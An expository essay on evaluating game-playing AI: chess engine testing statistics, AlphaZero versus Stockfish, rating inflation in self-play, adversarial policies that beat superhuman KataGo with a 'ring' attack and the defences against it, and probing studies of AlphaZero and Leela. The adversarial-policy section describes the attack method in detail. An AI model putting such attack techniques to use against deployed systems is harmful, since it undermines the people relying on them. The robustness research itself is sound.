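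Fishtest once used rating differences of −1.5 and +4.5 points as its two hypotheses. With 5% error rates, a change that added no strength would pass this test about 19% of the time, because 0 is well above the lower hypothesis. A user in *sprt and margin of error* tried the same settings on Komodo, a rival engine, comparing a version that searched eight half-moves ahead with one that searched seven. The deeper version had won 149 games, lost 30 and drawn 94 when the test stopped. He complained that the result had been beyond doubt long before then. Gary Linscott replied that the settings were meant for measuring small improvements, and that someone expecting a gain of 60 or 70 points would choose others.

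Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes how the system has since become more efficient. It now counts games in pairs, with five possible results from two losses to two wins. Many openings favour one colour, but if each version plays the better side once, the advantage largely cancels out and the test needs fewer games to detect a real difference. Fishtest also expresses its hypotheses in "normalized Elo", which adjusts for how much results vary, so the expected length of a test doesn't depend on the proportion of draws. Because the games run on other people's computers, it also checks statistically for contributors whose results look abnormal.

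None of these calculations depends on why the change should help. A developer may have a reason, but its quality doesn't affect whether the change is accepted.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

DeepMind's December 2017 preprint reported a 100-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish 8. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Chess.com's *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match* reports that 25 of the wins came with the white pieces. The Danish grandmaster Peter Heine Nielsen told the site that he had always wondered how a superior species would play chess and now felt he knew.

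Luck does not plausibly explain that result. If the players had been equal, the chance of AlphaZero winning all 28 decisive games would have been 1 in 2²⁸, or about one in 270 million. Doubts about the result concerned the match conditions.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the results "not particularly meaningful" in a comment to Chess.com, which Pineta reposted on the Lichess forum as *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it recognize critical positions and spend extra time on them, but this was useless because each program had exactly one minute per move. He also found the settings strange. According to chess24's later summary of the criticism, Stockfish had too little hash memory, which stores positions an engine has already analyzed, and ran on an unusual number of processor cores. The criticism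 implied that Stockfish might have won under fair conditions.

DeepMind played a second match in early 2018 and published it in the *Science* paper.

| | First match | Second match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.45% |
| Elo lead | about 100 | about 52 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per player, plus 15 seconds per move |
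| Stockfish's processor threads | 64 | 44 |
| Stockfish's hash memory | 1 GB | 32 GB |

The longer time control let Stockfish manage its own time. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, Stockfish's memory and processor settings matched those of the final of the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which it had won, and it also had endgame tables for positions with up to six pieces. DeepMind ran extra matches against a newer development version and against a version with a strong opening book, a stored collection of good opening moves. AlphaZero won all of these matches, and it also beat Stockfish when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

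The opening book helped Stockfish. Chess.com's *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* notes that Stockfish with the book won a substantial number of games when AlphaZero was Black. AlphaZero may have lost some of those games because DeepMind had it choose its opening moves with a little randomness, to avoid repeating the same game against a fixed book. Silver and colleagues say this randomness also led to more losses.

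AlphaZero's Elo lead was about half as large in the second match, and the share of draws rose from 72% to 84%. Strong engines draw more often when they have more time, and draws pull any score towards 50%, so the smaller lead doesn't mean that unfair conditions explained half of the first result. AlphaZero still won 155 of the 161 games that weren't drawn.

The second match dealt well with the objections about time, memory and openings, but it could not fully settle the question of equal hardware. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialized AI chips, which Stockfish cannot use, and Stockfish ran on ordinary processors. DeepMind gave each program the kind of machine it was designed for, which is a reasonable way to compare complete systems but doesn't show which method would be stronger on a machine of the same cost. DeepMind also ran all of these games itself.

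### Ratings from games between relatives

If a pool of players contains only versions of one program, their Elo ratings can rise faster than the program's strength against anyone else.

Suppose 20 networks in a row each score 55% against the one before. Each score corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points, so the leads add up to about 700 points, which predicts that the last network would score 98% against the first. The real gap may be smaller, partly because each network was selected for a good result in a short match. A network that was no stronger than its predecessor but passed AlphaGo Zero's gate by luck would still show a lead of at least 35 points in that match. A network can also get better at exploiting habits of closely related networks that an outside opponent may not share.

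When DeepMind rated the versions of AlphaGo, it included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol because, as Silver and colleagues wrote, the ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". Wu also measured KataGo against two other programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. On a scale where ELF is at about 0, KataGo's successive network sizes reached −1,276, −850, −329 and +76.

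A direct match can also check a rating. Based on games with five seconds per move, the final AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points above AlphaGo Master. That gap predicts 87 wins in 100 games, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 when they played a match with two hours per player. The agreement is reassuring, although the two programs were closely related.

The formula can also be wrong for human players. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (FIDE, 2025) describes an earlier analysis of 53,305 tournaments from 2010 to 2014, in which the results did not match the official table of expected scores from FIDE, the world chess federation. In March 2024, FIDE compressed its ratings to make the table and the results match again.

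### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Elo gives each player a single rating, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Suppose each of them scores 75% against the player they usually beat. The best-fitting ratings are then all equal and predict 50% for every pairing, and playing more games does not correct the error.

In *self taught ai is best yet at strategy game go*, David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, says that bots in self-play often beat their predecessor but forget how to beat earlier versions of themselves. A gating match against only the current best network cannot detect this. Every new network could pass its match even if the latest one had become weak against a version from weeks before. Similarly, an adversarial policy, which is a player trained only to beat one particular program, can beat that program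 without playing well in general.

Developers can look for circles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, by testing a new version against many old ones and against unrelated programs. DeepMind played different versions of AlphaGo Zero against each other and reported smooth progress, without the swings and forgetting that earlier research had suggested. That is good evidence about those opponents, but no test can include every possible opponent.

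### Thinking time and openings

Which player is stronger can also depend on how much time or search each move gets. In the preprint, AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, so its lead at one minute per move is little evidence of how it would do with a fraction of a second per move. KataGo's gating matches used 300 or 400 search positions per move, while someone analyzing a game at home may let the program search far more. A network that is better with little search will usually be better with more, but the gating matches did not test this.

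Openings can change the result too. In the preprint, AlphaZero and Stockfish also played 100 games from each of 12 popular openings, and AlphaZero came out ahead in every one. But ChessBase pointed out that AlphaZero lost some of the 50-game halves it played as Black. In one such half, from a line of the Sicilian Defence, it won three games, lost seven and drew 40. In the later match from the TCEC openings, both programs lost more often, because many of those positions already favour one side. Such positions are useful in engine tournaments because two very strong engines would draw most of their games from the normal starting position.

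## Can a program that plays at superhuman level still lose to a simple plan?

By 2022 KataGo was far stronger than any human professional. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to play against KataGo that beat it almost every time. Beginners can beat this program, but it wins against KataGo by steering the game towards a kind of position that KataGo misjudges.

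### Training against a frozen opponent

The researchers kept the strongest KataGo network of June 2022 fixed and trained a much smaller network against it. The smaller network started from random settings and played about a million games against KataGo. In self-play, a program learns from the moves of both sides, but this attacker learned only from its own because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it.

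The researchers also changed the attacker's tree search. A program normally predicts its opponent's replies with its own policy network, but the attacker used KataGo's, so it looked for lines of play that work against KataGo in particular. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they did not use its weights.

A player that starts by making random moves would lose every game to KataGo and learn very little. The attacker therefore trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it won often enough. Towards the end of training, KataGo used more and more search.

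The first attacker they trained won on what was close to a technicality. It claimed one corner and left stray stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo, playing without search, passed because it estimated it was winning easily. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game. The computer rules do not remove hopeless stones before counting, so KataGo got no points for the territory containing the stray stones. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games, so they trained a new one.

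The second attacker won by capturing stones. It used 600 search positions per move in all these games.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 positions | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million positions | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million positions | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are rough because each is based on 50 games. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo outplays every human once it searches more than about 128 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the attacker took 14% of the computing used to train KataGo's network.

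A score of 97.3% corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points, so a rating based only on these games would put the attacker far above the best humans. But one of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the attacker, and after more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS, it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. Elo ratings cannot represent this kind of cycle, in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and almost any club player beats the attacker.

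### The ring

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group. The opponent captures the whole group by occupying every empty point next to it.

The attacker first places a few stones in an area that KataGo controls. By normal standards these stones are dead. KataGo's stones close in around them and eventually form a ring, which gives the cyclic attack its name. The attacker then builds a wall around the outside of the ring. KataGo now has to break through the wall or capture the small group in the middle, and capturing it is usually easy. KataGo plays elsewhere instead, and the attacker fills the last empty points and takes the entire ring.

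In a game that Wang and colleagues analyze in detail, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances passed 90% before move 10. The attacker set up its small group at about move 20 and started the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, more than 100 moves later, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In games like this, KataGo typically puts its winning chances at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo may still rate itself as winning many moves after the group can no longer be saved.

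The researchers checked that the ring itself was the cause. They took positions with a closed ring and changed a stone or two to open the ring without changing the best moves or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently, which is good evidence because a player who understood the position would treat both boards alike.

Searching more positions helps KataGo look ahead to the capture, but less than one might expect. In ten positions where KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 search positions, it found a winning move in eight when it searched 500,000. But after training against deeper search, the attacker set traps in which KataGo's last chance to escape came about eight moves before the capture instead of about six. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million search positions per move, it still chose a losing move every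 time when it searched a billion.

### People and other programs

Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the plan without a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, which ran a version of KataGo set up by someone else. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones. The grandmaster Shin Jinseo, by contrast, beat KataGo after receiving two free stones.

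Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each searched 100,000 positions per move. Other players have since used the ring against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent. The trained attacker did less well against programs it had not trained against, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but a player of its general strength should not have won any of these games.

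Programs other than KataGo and its relatives can have weaknesses of this sort. Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and colleagues used a similar method against a copy of AlphaZero that searched 800 positions per move, and won 65% of games. It is less certain that this copy was stronger than the best humans.

Lan and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for errors without playing whole games. They added two moves to a position, chosen so that KataGo's estimate after searching 800 positions hardly changed. When it searched fewer than 50, KataGo played badly. Wang and colleagues object that an opponent could not bring such a position about, because one of the added moves is a poor move by KataGo itself. The objection is fair if the question is whether somebody can beat KataGo, but the experiment still shows that the program's judgement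 can change when its own deeper search gives almost the same estimate as before.

### Three defences

In December 2022, David Wu, KataGo's main developer, responded by having KataGo start about 0.08% of its self-play games from positions he had picked, each with a ring attack in progress. Over the following months, the original attacker almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved network. It still used a ring, and it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

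Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of Wu's defence and two others.

One defence was to train KataGo against the attacker, then train the attacker against the new KataGo, and repeat this for nine rounds. The other defence was to change the kind of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that the rule breaks down for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. This program won two of three games against professionals.

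They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

| Defended program | New attack | Attacker's win rate (KataGo-side search per move) | Attacker's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% (512) | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the ninth round | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 26% |
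| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

Each figure is the computing used to train the attacker as a share of the computing used to train the defended program. It includes the training of any older attackers that the new one started from. The last figure is high because the transformer was trained only briefly. Even so, the extra training needed to attack the transformer used less computing than training the transformer did.

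The gift attack is the only one in the table without a ring. *Beyond the Board* (2024), an article about the same experiments, explains how it works. KataGo plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two stones for nothing. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but the rules forbid a move that repeats an earlier board position. The attacker uses the delay to revive a dead group. The mistake is odd because KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids.

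The other attacks look quite different on the board. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu cautioned against giving much weight to which variant an attacker happens to find, because they all aim at a ring. A person who can stop one can almost certainly stop them all, but KataGo's networks learned to stop the variants they had trained on and then lost to the next one.

The transformer's losses suggest that Wu's explanation is at least incomplete. It lost 2.5% of games even to the original attacker, which had not been trained against it. *Beyond the Board* suggests that self-play training may be the common cause. That is plausible, but Tseng and colleagues tested only one transformer, of modest depth, and they do not rule out that a much deeper one would do better.

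The defences did help. After Wu added examples of the newest attacks in February 2024, the win rate of one ring attacker fell from 65% to 3%. The program trained for nine rounds was also hard for outsiders to beat at high search, as the 4% in the table shows. But finding attacks took much more computing than defending against them once they were known. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 days of work on one graphics processor, and training the attackers took 5,114. To break the May 2024 network, Tseng and colleagues needed 293 processor-days on top of an existing attacker, less than 1% of the computing used to train that network.

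The May 2024 network is the newest one they attacked. KataGo's developers began releasing networks with a larger design that same month, and the experiments don't show how those networks, or the ones from 2025 and 2026, would do against a newly trained attacker. Twice, Wu's additions stopped the known attacks and newly trained attackers then found a way to win again, so it would be rash to assume that the problem is gone.

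### Why matches and ratings did not reveal it

In a gating match, a new network plays a closely related one. If both misjudge rings, neither tries to build one around the other's stones, so being unable to defend doesn't lower their ratings. Self-play has the same problem, because the program gets few chances to learn about positions it never tries to reach.

Average results can also hide this kind of weakness. Suppose that one version of KataGo had the weakness and another did not, and that a decisive ring came up by accident in one game in 10,000 (an invented figure). A match of 400 games would have only about a 4% chance of containing such a ring. If the version without the weakness won every game with a ring instead of half of them, its advantage would be about 0.03 Elo points, and no developer tests for differences that small.

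A gate can even block a defence. The network from the nine rounds was about 107 Elo points weaker in normal play, and the original KataGo network won 66% of games against it at 4,096 search positions, so a gate like AlphaGo Zero's would have rejected it. Tseng and colleagues also found that their transformer became more vulnerable to the original attack as it grew stronger during training, which its rating alone would not have shown.

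Outside opponents did not find the problem either. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to study, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring before their attacker did. Lee Sedol had found a weakness in AlphaGo in game 4, but he was looking for one. Most people who play against a strong engine are trying to play good moves, which rarely lead to these positions.

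### Was anyone promised more than average strength?

Arguably, none of this contradicts the claim that KataGo is superhuman. A rating predicts results against the opponents a player normally meets, and nobody claimed that the program had no bad positions. People have them too. Professionals study each other's games for weaknesses, and Kasparov resigned a drawn game against Deep Blue because he trusted the machine too much.

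The reply is right about ratings. Rings are almost never a problem for a student who asks KataGo for the best move in an ordinary game, and the 2022 results give no reason to doubt its evaluation of a normal opening. The attacker also had an advantage that no human opponent gets, because it played a million games against an opponent that could not learn from them. Nobody has tried this on a grandmaster, so we don't know how well one would do.

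The comparison with people is weaker for the kind of mistake. Tseng and colleagues propose a standard called human robustness. A program fails it if an observer who knows where the program is about to go wrong could hand the decision to a person of ordinary skill, and that person would consistently and knowingly do much better. Every program they tested failed, because an amateur can defend against these attacks virtually every time. Kasparov's resignation was different, since an ordinary player in his position would have been very unlikely to find the draw.

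People also learn more from a loss. A club player who loses a ring once will watch for rings of any shape afterwards. KataGo's networks needed many examples, and then failed again when the group in the middle had a different shape. A program that kept learning while under attack might do better. Tseng and colleagues recommend trying this but did not test it.

Only the first attacker needed the million games. Pelrine learned the plan from game records, and other players copied it. Since then, the rating of any KataGo version that still misjudges the ring has been a poor predictor of its chances against a competent opponent who knows about the ring.

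## Which human chess ideas can be found inside AlphaZero?

KataGo was public for years before anyone noticed that it misjudged rings of stones, so good results can hide gaps in what a program knows. Researchers can also look for knowledge directly, in the numbers a network computes while choosing a move. AlphaZero is a good program to study this way because it learned chess from the rules alone. If its network contains human ideas, it can't have copied them from human games.

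McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for well over a hundred human chess ideas in AlphaZero's network. Most of the team worked at DeepMind or Google, and it included Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007. They trained AlphaZero for a million steps, saved versions of the network along the way, and studied the network without its search.

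### From the bishop pair to a score

In this study, a concept is a function that takes a position and returns a number. The function for the bishop pair, for example, returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts, such as Stockfish 8's score for how freely each side's pieces can move, return a range of values. The researchers used the parts of Stockfish 8's evaluation function as concepts, along with 116 that they programmed themselves.

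AlphaZero's network has 20 layers, and each layer turns a position into 16,384 numbers, its activations. To find out whether layer 10, say, contains the bishop pair, the researchers train a linear probe on that layer. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds everything up and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

g(z) = σ(w·z + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here z stands for the activations, w for the weights and b for a constant. A result above one half counts as a yes. Training adjusts w and b but does not change AlphaZero's network. It also penalizes large weights, which pushes most of them to zero. The probe is therefore sparse, meaning it uses only a small share of the activations.

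The positions came from 100,000 human games. Each probe trained on up to 100,000 positions, and for yes-or-no concepts half of them had the concept and half did not. The researchers then scored the probe on positions it had not seen, using

score = 2 × (share of correct answers) − 1.

Guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. A hypothetical probe that was right about the bishop pair in 90% of the test positions would score 0.8. For concepts with a range of values, the score is r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average.

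The researchers repeated this for each layer and for many versions of the network saved during training, then plotted the scores on a grid with layers along one side and training steps along the other. The grid shows what the network learned, when, and in which layers. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) describes the bishop pair as showing up most clearly very late in training, in the middle to late layers.

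A network cannot add information to its input, but it can put the information already there into a more usable form. A probe on the raw board could find the bishop pair by counting bishops over all 64 squares, but the penalty discourages using so many weights. A score that rises from the input to layer 10 therefore suggests that the network has gathered the information into fewer numbers. The researchers also ran probes on an untrained network and on random labels to tell what training had added.

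### What appears, and when

For many concepts, the scores stay low in every layer until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they rise quickly over the first layers and level off around layer 10. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports an r² above 0.75 for Stockfish's total evaluation from 64,000 steps onwards. A simple formula could thus recover most of the variation in Stockfish's evaluations from a network trained without Stockfish. But several pawn concepts scored low throughout, perhaps because the sparse probes handle them badly.

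In the 12 positions where the probe most overestimated Stockfish's evaluation for White, White could take Black's queen, often halfway through a queen trade. Stockfish's evaluation function can leave out such captures because its search plays the trade out. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of a trade, so its network has to account for the capture.

The researchers also examined how these concepts relate to AlphaZero's estimate of who will win. They predicted the estimate from the difference in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, giving each type of piece a weight relative to the pawn's. After 128,000 training steps, the weights were close to the values that beginners learn, which are about 3 pawns for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, although nobody had told AlphaZero these values. When the researchers predicted the estimate from broader concepts,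 material mattered from very early in training, while king safety and mobility gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps.

Stockfish's threats score behaved differently, becoming easier to read as AlphaZero improved and then harder as it improved further. AlphaZero may have come to weigh threats differently from Stockfish, or the information may still have been there in a form that a linear probe misses. Narrower concepts, such as whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move, remained easy to read, so the trained network had clearly not stopped representing threats. AlphaZero also beat Stockfish 8, so there is no reason to expect their evaluations to keep matching. Under either explanation, how easily a human concept can be read from the network does not measure how well it plays.

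Testing for a list of human concepts can only reveal the concepts on that list. To look for others, the researchers broke each layer's activations down into 36 recurring patterns without specifying in advance what the patterns should mean. Some made sense, such as one in the third layer that showed how many enemy pieces could move to each square. But most of the patterns in the later layers remain unexplained, and the scores for the listed concepts had also stopped rising by those layers. The second half of the network may be choosing between moves, or it may be using ideas that weren't on the list. DeepMind later tried to extract such ideas and teach them to grandmasters.

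### Kramnik explains results that were already in

Kramnik studied games between four versions from a single training run, with 100 games for each pairing.

| Training steps | Later version's wins, draws and losses | What the later version did better, according to Kramnik |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 and 32,000 | 100, 0, 0 | Judged material accurately in complex positions |
| 32,000 and 64,000 | 79, 20, 1 | Understood king safety and long-term sacrifices |
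| 64,000 and 128,000 | 52, 20, 8 | Knew which attacks would succeed and which would fail |

The last row adds up to only 80 games, possibly because "20" is a misprint for 40 draws. The 2021 version gives no tally for these games, but it reports separate matches between the same versions of AlphaZero from chosen openings. The 128,000-step version led by 152 Elo points from sharp, tactical openings and by 123 from quiet, positional ones. The tally in the table corresponds to a lead of about 164 points with 40 draws and about 215 with 20. The first figure is closer to the results of the separate matches, so a misprint is more likely, but this is only a guess. The 128,000-step version was stronger either way.

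The results showed that each version was better than the one before, and a gating match would have promoted it without Kramnik's help. Kramnik described what had improved, but he had the games in front of him, and an expert can usually find a reason for a result after the fact. He did not have to predict the winner from two versions' ideas.

His account is more convincing because he gave it before he saw the rest of the study, and because the analysis of AlphaZero's winning estimates independently showed that material came first and king safety later. Matches from chosen openings tested his claim that AlphaZero seemed to learn tactics before positional play, with 1,000 games for each type of opening. From 32,000 to 64,000 steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in the tactical openings and 343 in the positional ones. Luck could easily produce that 22-point difference over that many games.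 The later difference of 29 points is harder to put down to luck, but there were only ten openings of each type, and McGrath and colleagues call the evidence circumstantial.

### The same training, opposite openings

In the Ruy Lopez opening, White's third move brings a bishop out to attack a knight. Black's two main replies are 3...a6, which challenges the bishop with a pawn, and 3...Nf6, the Berlin defence, which brings out the other knight. For many years people thought the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik made it popular at the top level. Many experts now consider the two replies equally good.

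The researchers trained AlphaZero four times with the same method, changing only the random starting point. These are the probabilities that the finished networks gave each reply before any search:

| Training run | Berlin defence (3...Nf6) | Pawn move (3...a6) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| Second | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| Third | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Fourth | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Although the two moves are about equally good, each of the four networks gave one a much higher probability than the other. Two of the networks favored the opposite move from the other two. In the case that the researchers followed through training, the preference appeared early, after about 100,000 steps.

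This makes it hard to infer from how well a program plays what it has learned. When two moves are equally good, the choice between them has little effect on the score, so a rating can't be used to tell which one a network tends to choose. Someone who studied only the second network might conclude that strong self-taught programs discover the Berlin defence, but the first network is a counterexample. The result also supports Bailey's view that AlphaGo's move 37 was not inevitable.

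The broader concepts were much more stable. When the researchers repeated their probes on a second training run, the concepts developed in nearly the same way, and the piece values were similar across three runs. Training on the same game seems to lead to the same basic ideas, but not always to the same choices based on them. McGrath and colleagues do not report playing the four runs against each other, so their equal strength is an assumption.

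AlphaZero's choice of first moves also developed differently from that of human players. Nearly all recorded games from before 1800 begin with the king's pawn, and players took up other first moves over the following centuries. AlphaZero started by giving all 20 legal first moves about the same probability and then narrowed them down. The difference may be due more to which games were recorded than to how people learn chess, because the old games come from fairly skilled players, while AlphaZero's include those it played as a complete beginner.

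### Readable does not mean used

A probe shows that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it to choose a move. For example, probes could read Stockfish's "imbalance" score, which rates particular combinations of pieces, from AlphaZero's early layers. But the score added almost nothing to predictions of AlphaZero's estimate of its winning chances, and probes could no longer read it by the end of the network. A probe can also pick up something that tends to occur together with the concept instead of the concept itself.

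To test whether a concept affects AlphaZero's move, researchers can change the concept in a position and see whether the move changes, but changing one concept can also change others. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check. Researchers can change AlphaZero's activations instead, but this may put the network into a state that no real position would produce.

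A study using Chess960 found the same limit. In this variant, the pieces on the back row start in a random order, so memorized openings are useless. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a large network that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search. They trained probes for six concepts, such as control of the centre, on standard chess positions, then tested the probes on 240 Chess960 positions that strong players had labelled.

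The probes were less accurate on the shuffled positions. For knight outposts, which are secure advanced squares for a knight, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4% with the best type of probe. Lomasov and colleagues summarize the drop as 10–20% and conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns. But the drops they report across six concepts and three types of probe range from about 1.5 to 12 percentage points, and only four of the 18 reach 10. Part of the drop may also be due to the probes, which were trained on standard positions.

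The study reports that the network itself falls from a rating of about 2,750 to nearer amateur level when it plays Chess960. Its play became much worse even though the concepts could still be partly read from the network, which suggests that the concepts were not enough to produce good moves. The study did not intervene on the concepts inside the network, so it cannot show which of them the network was using.

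The concepts also became harder to read in the deeper layers, falling to 50–65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues call these later representations "alien". They may be, but McGrath and colleagues saw similar declines in AlphaZero and suggested a simpler explanation, that later layers may use an intermediate result and then discard it.

### Testing look-ahead by changing the network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, intervened on the network of Leela Chess Zero, a free engine modeled on AlphaZero. Without any search, its policy network reaches a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. The researchers wanted to know whether the network picks moves by their general appearance or by calculating what will happen next.

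Leela's network is a transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers started from 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning move, and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, the activations for h4 should affect its decision to move the knight.

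To test this, they made a small edit to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that changed Leela's move but hardly affected the weaker network. They ran Leela on both boards and copied the activations for one square, at one layer, from the edited board into the run on the original. If Leela did not use the information stored at that square, its move should stay the same.

Overwriting the square of the player's next move at layer 10 had a large average effect, enough to cut the probability of the right move from 50% to about 13%. Overwriting the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, leaving out the changed square and the square of the first move, would cut it only to about 37%. This partly answers the worry about unnatural states, because the same kind of damage elsewhere did much less harm.

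A transformer passes information between squares through attention heads, and the researchers also found that one head in layer 12 often carried this information from the square of the future move back to the square of the immediate one. They set that single connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, and in more than 10% of the puzzles this was enough to cut a 50% probability to 18% or less. It had a much larger effect than removing all of that head's other connections together. A probe identified the square of the future move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

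This is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions. But the researchers chose difficult puzzles that Leela solves, so the results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several. Leela is a relative of AlphaZero with a different kind of network, so the finding may not apply to AlphaZero.

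### When Leela finds the right move and plays another

An idea that a network uses may still not determine its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", an earlier layer ranked the correct move first, but the network finally chose a different one.

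Most of the solutions were sacrifices, and in 68% of cases Leela chose a quiet move instead. In 97% of the puzzles, Leela's value output was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose. The researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and found that look-ahead was working much as usual, so predicting Leela's move from its look-ahead would have given the wrong answer.

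The later layers increasingly favoured cautious moves, so Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations in the opposite direction. The best setting made the network put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats, and it recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Caution therefore seems to be a large part of why they were forgotten. In a general set of puzzles, the same change also solved 34% of those that no layer had solved before, so not all of the improvement came from restoring a lost answer. Puzzles often involve sacrifices, so bolder play will do better on them anyway.

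The final layer improves the network's play overall. When the layers' move choices competed in a tournament, the final layer raised the network's rating from 1,670 to 2,268. A developer who compared results with and without the layer would be right to keep it, but couldn't tell from those results that it discards some winning moves. With enough search, the full engine finds most of those moves again.

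In a 2026 study, Litman also found that a network can use different parts for the same idea at different levels of play. Maia-3 is a network that imitates human players and takes a rating as one of its inputs, so it can play like a beginner or an expert with the same weights. Litman switched off each of its 128 attention heads in turn, at ratings from 700 to 2,500, and measured the effect on particular moves. For knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, the heads that mattered lay deeper in the network as the rating rose, by an average of 0.88 of a layer out of eight. One early head contributed about the same amount throughout, while two deeper heads grew to account for about 30% of the total effect. An explanation of how Maia-3 finds forks at a beginner's rating would therefore leave out much of how it finds them at an expert's. The main results come from one mid-sized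 model trained to play like people, so they may not hold for engines like AlphaZero.

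## Can grandmasters learn what AlphaZero knows and they do not?

Some of the patterns that McGrath and colleagues could not explain in AlphaZero's later layers may be knowledge that no human player has. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev, McGrath and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such knowledge and teach it to four of the world's best chess players.

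"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" uses H for everything humans know and M for everything the machine knows. The concept of the bishop pair, for example, is in both. M − H is the knowledge that only the machine has. The paper's best-known example is AlphaGo's move 37. Since stronger engines rate other moves in that position about as highly, it is hard to say exactly what AlphaGo knew that professionals didn't.

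In a clearer chess example, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 and starts to regroup on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to respond, but Schut and colleagues report that it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

A program might find such a move because it has an idea that people lack, because it combines familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, or because it calculates further. Schut and colleagues count the first two as superhuman knowledge, but not the third. Much of the doubt about their results concerns whether anyone can separate knowledge from calculation in practice.

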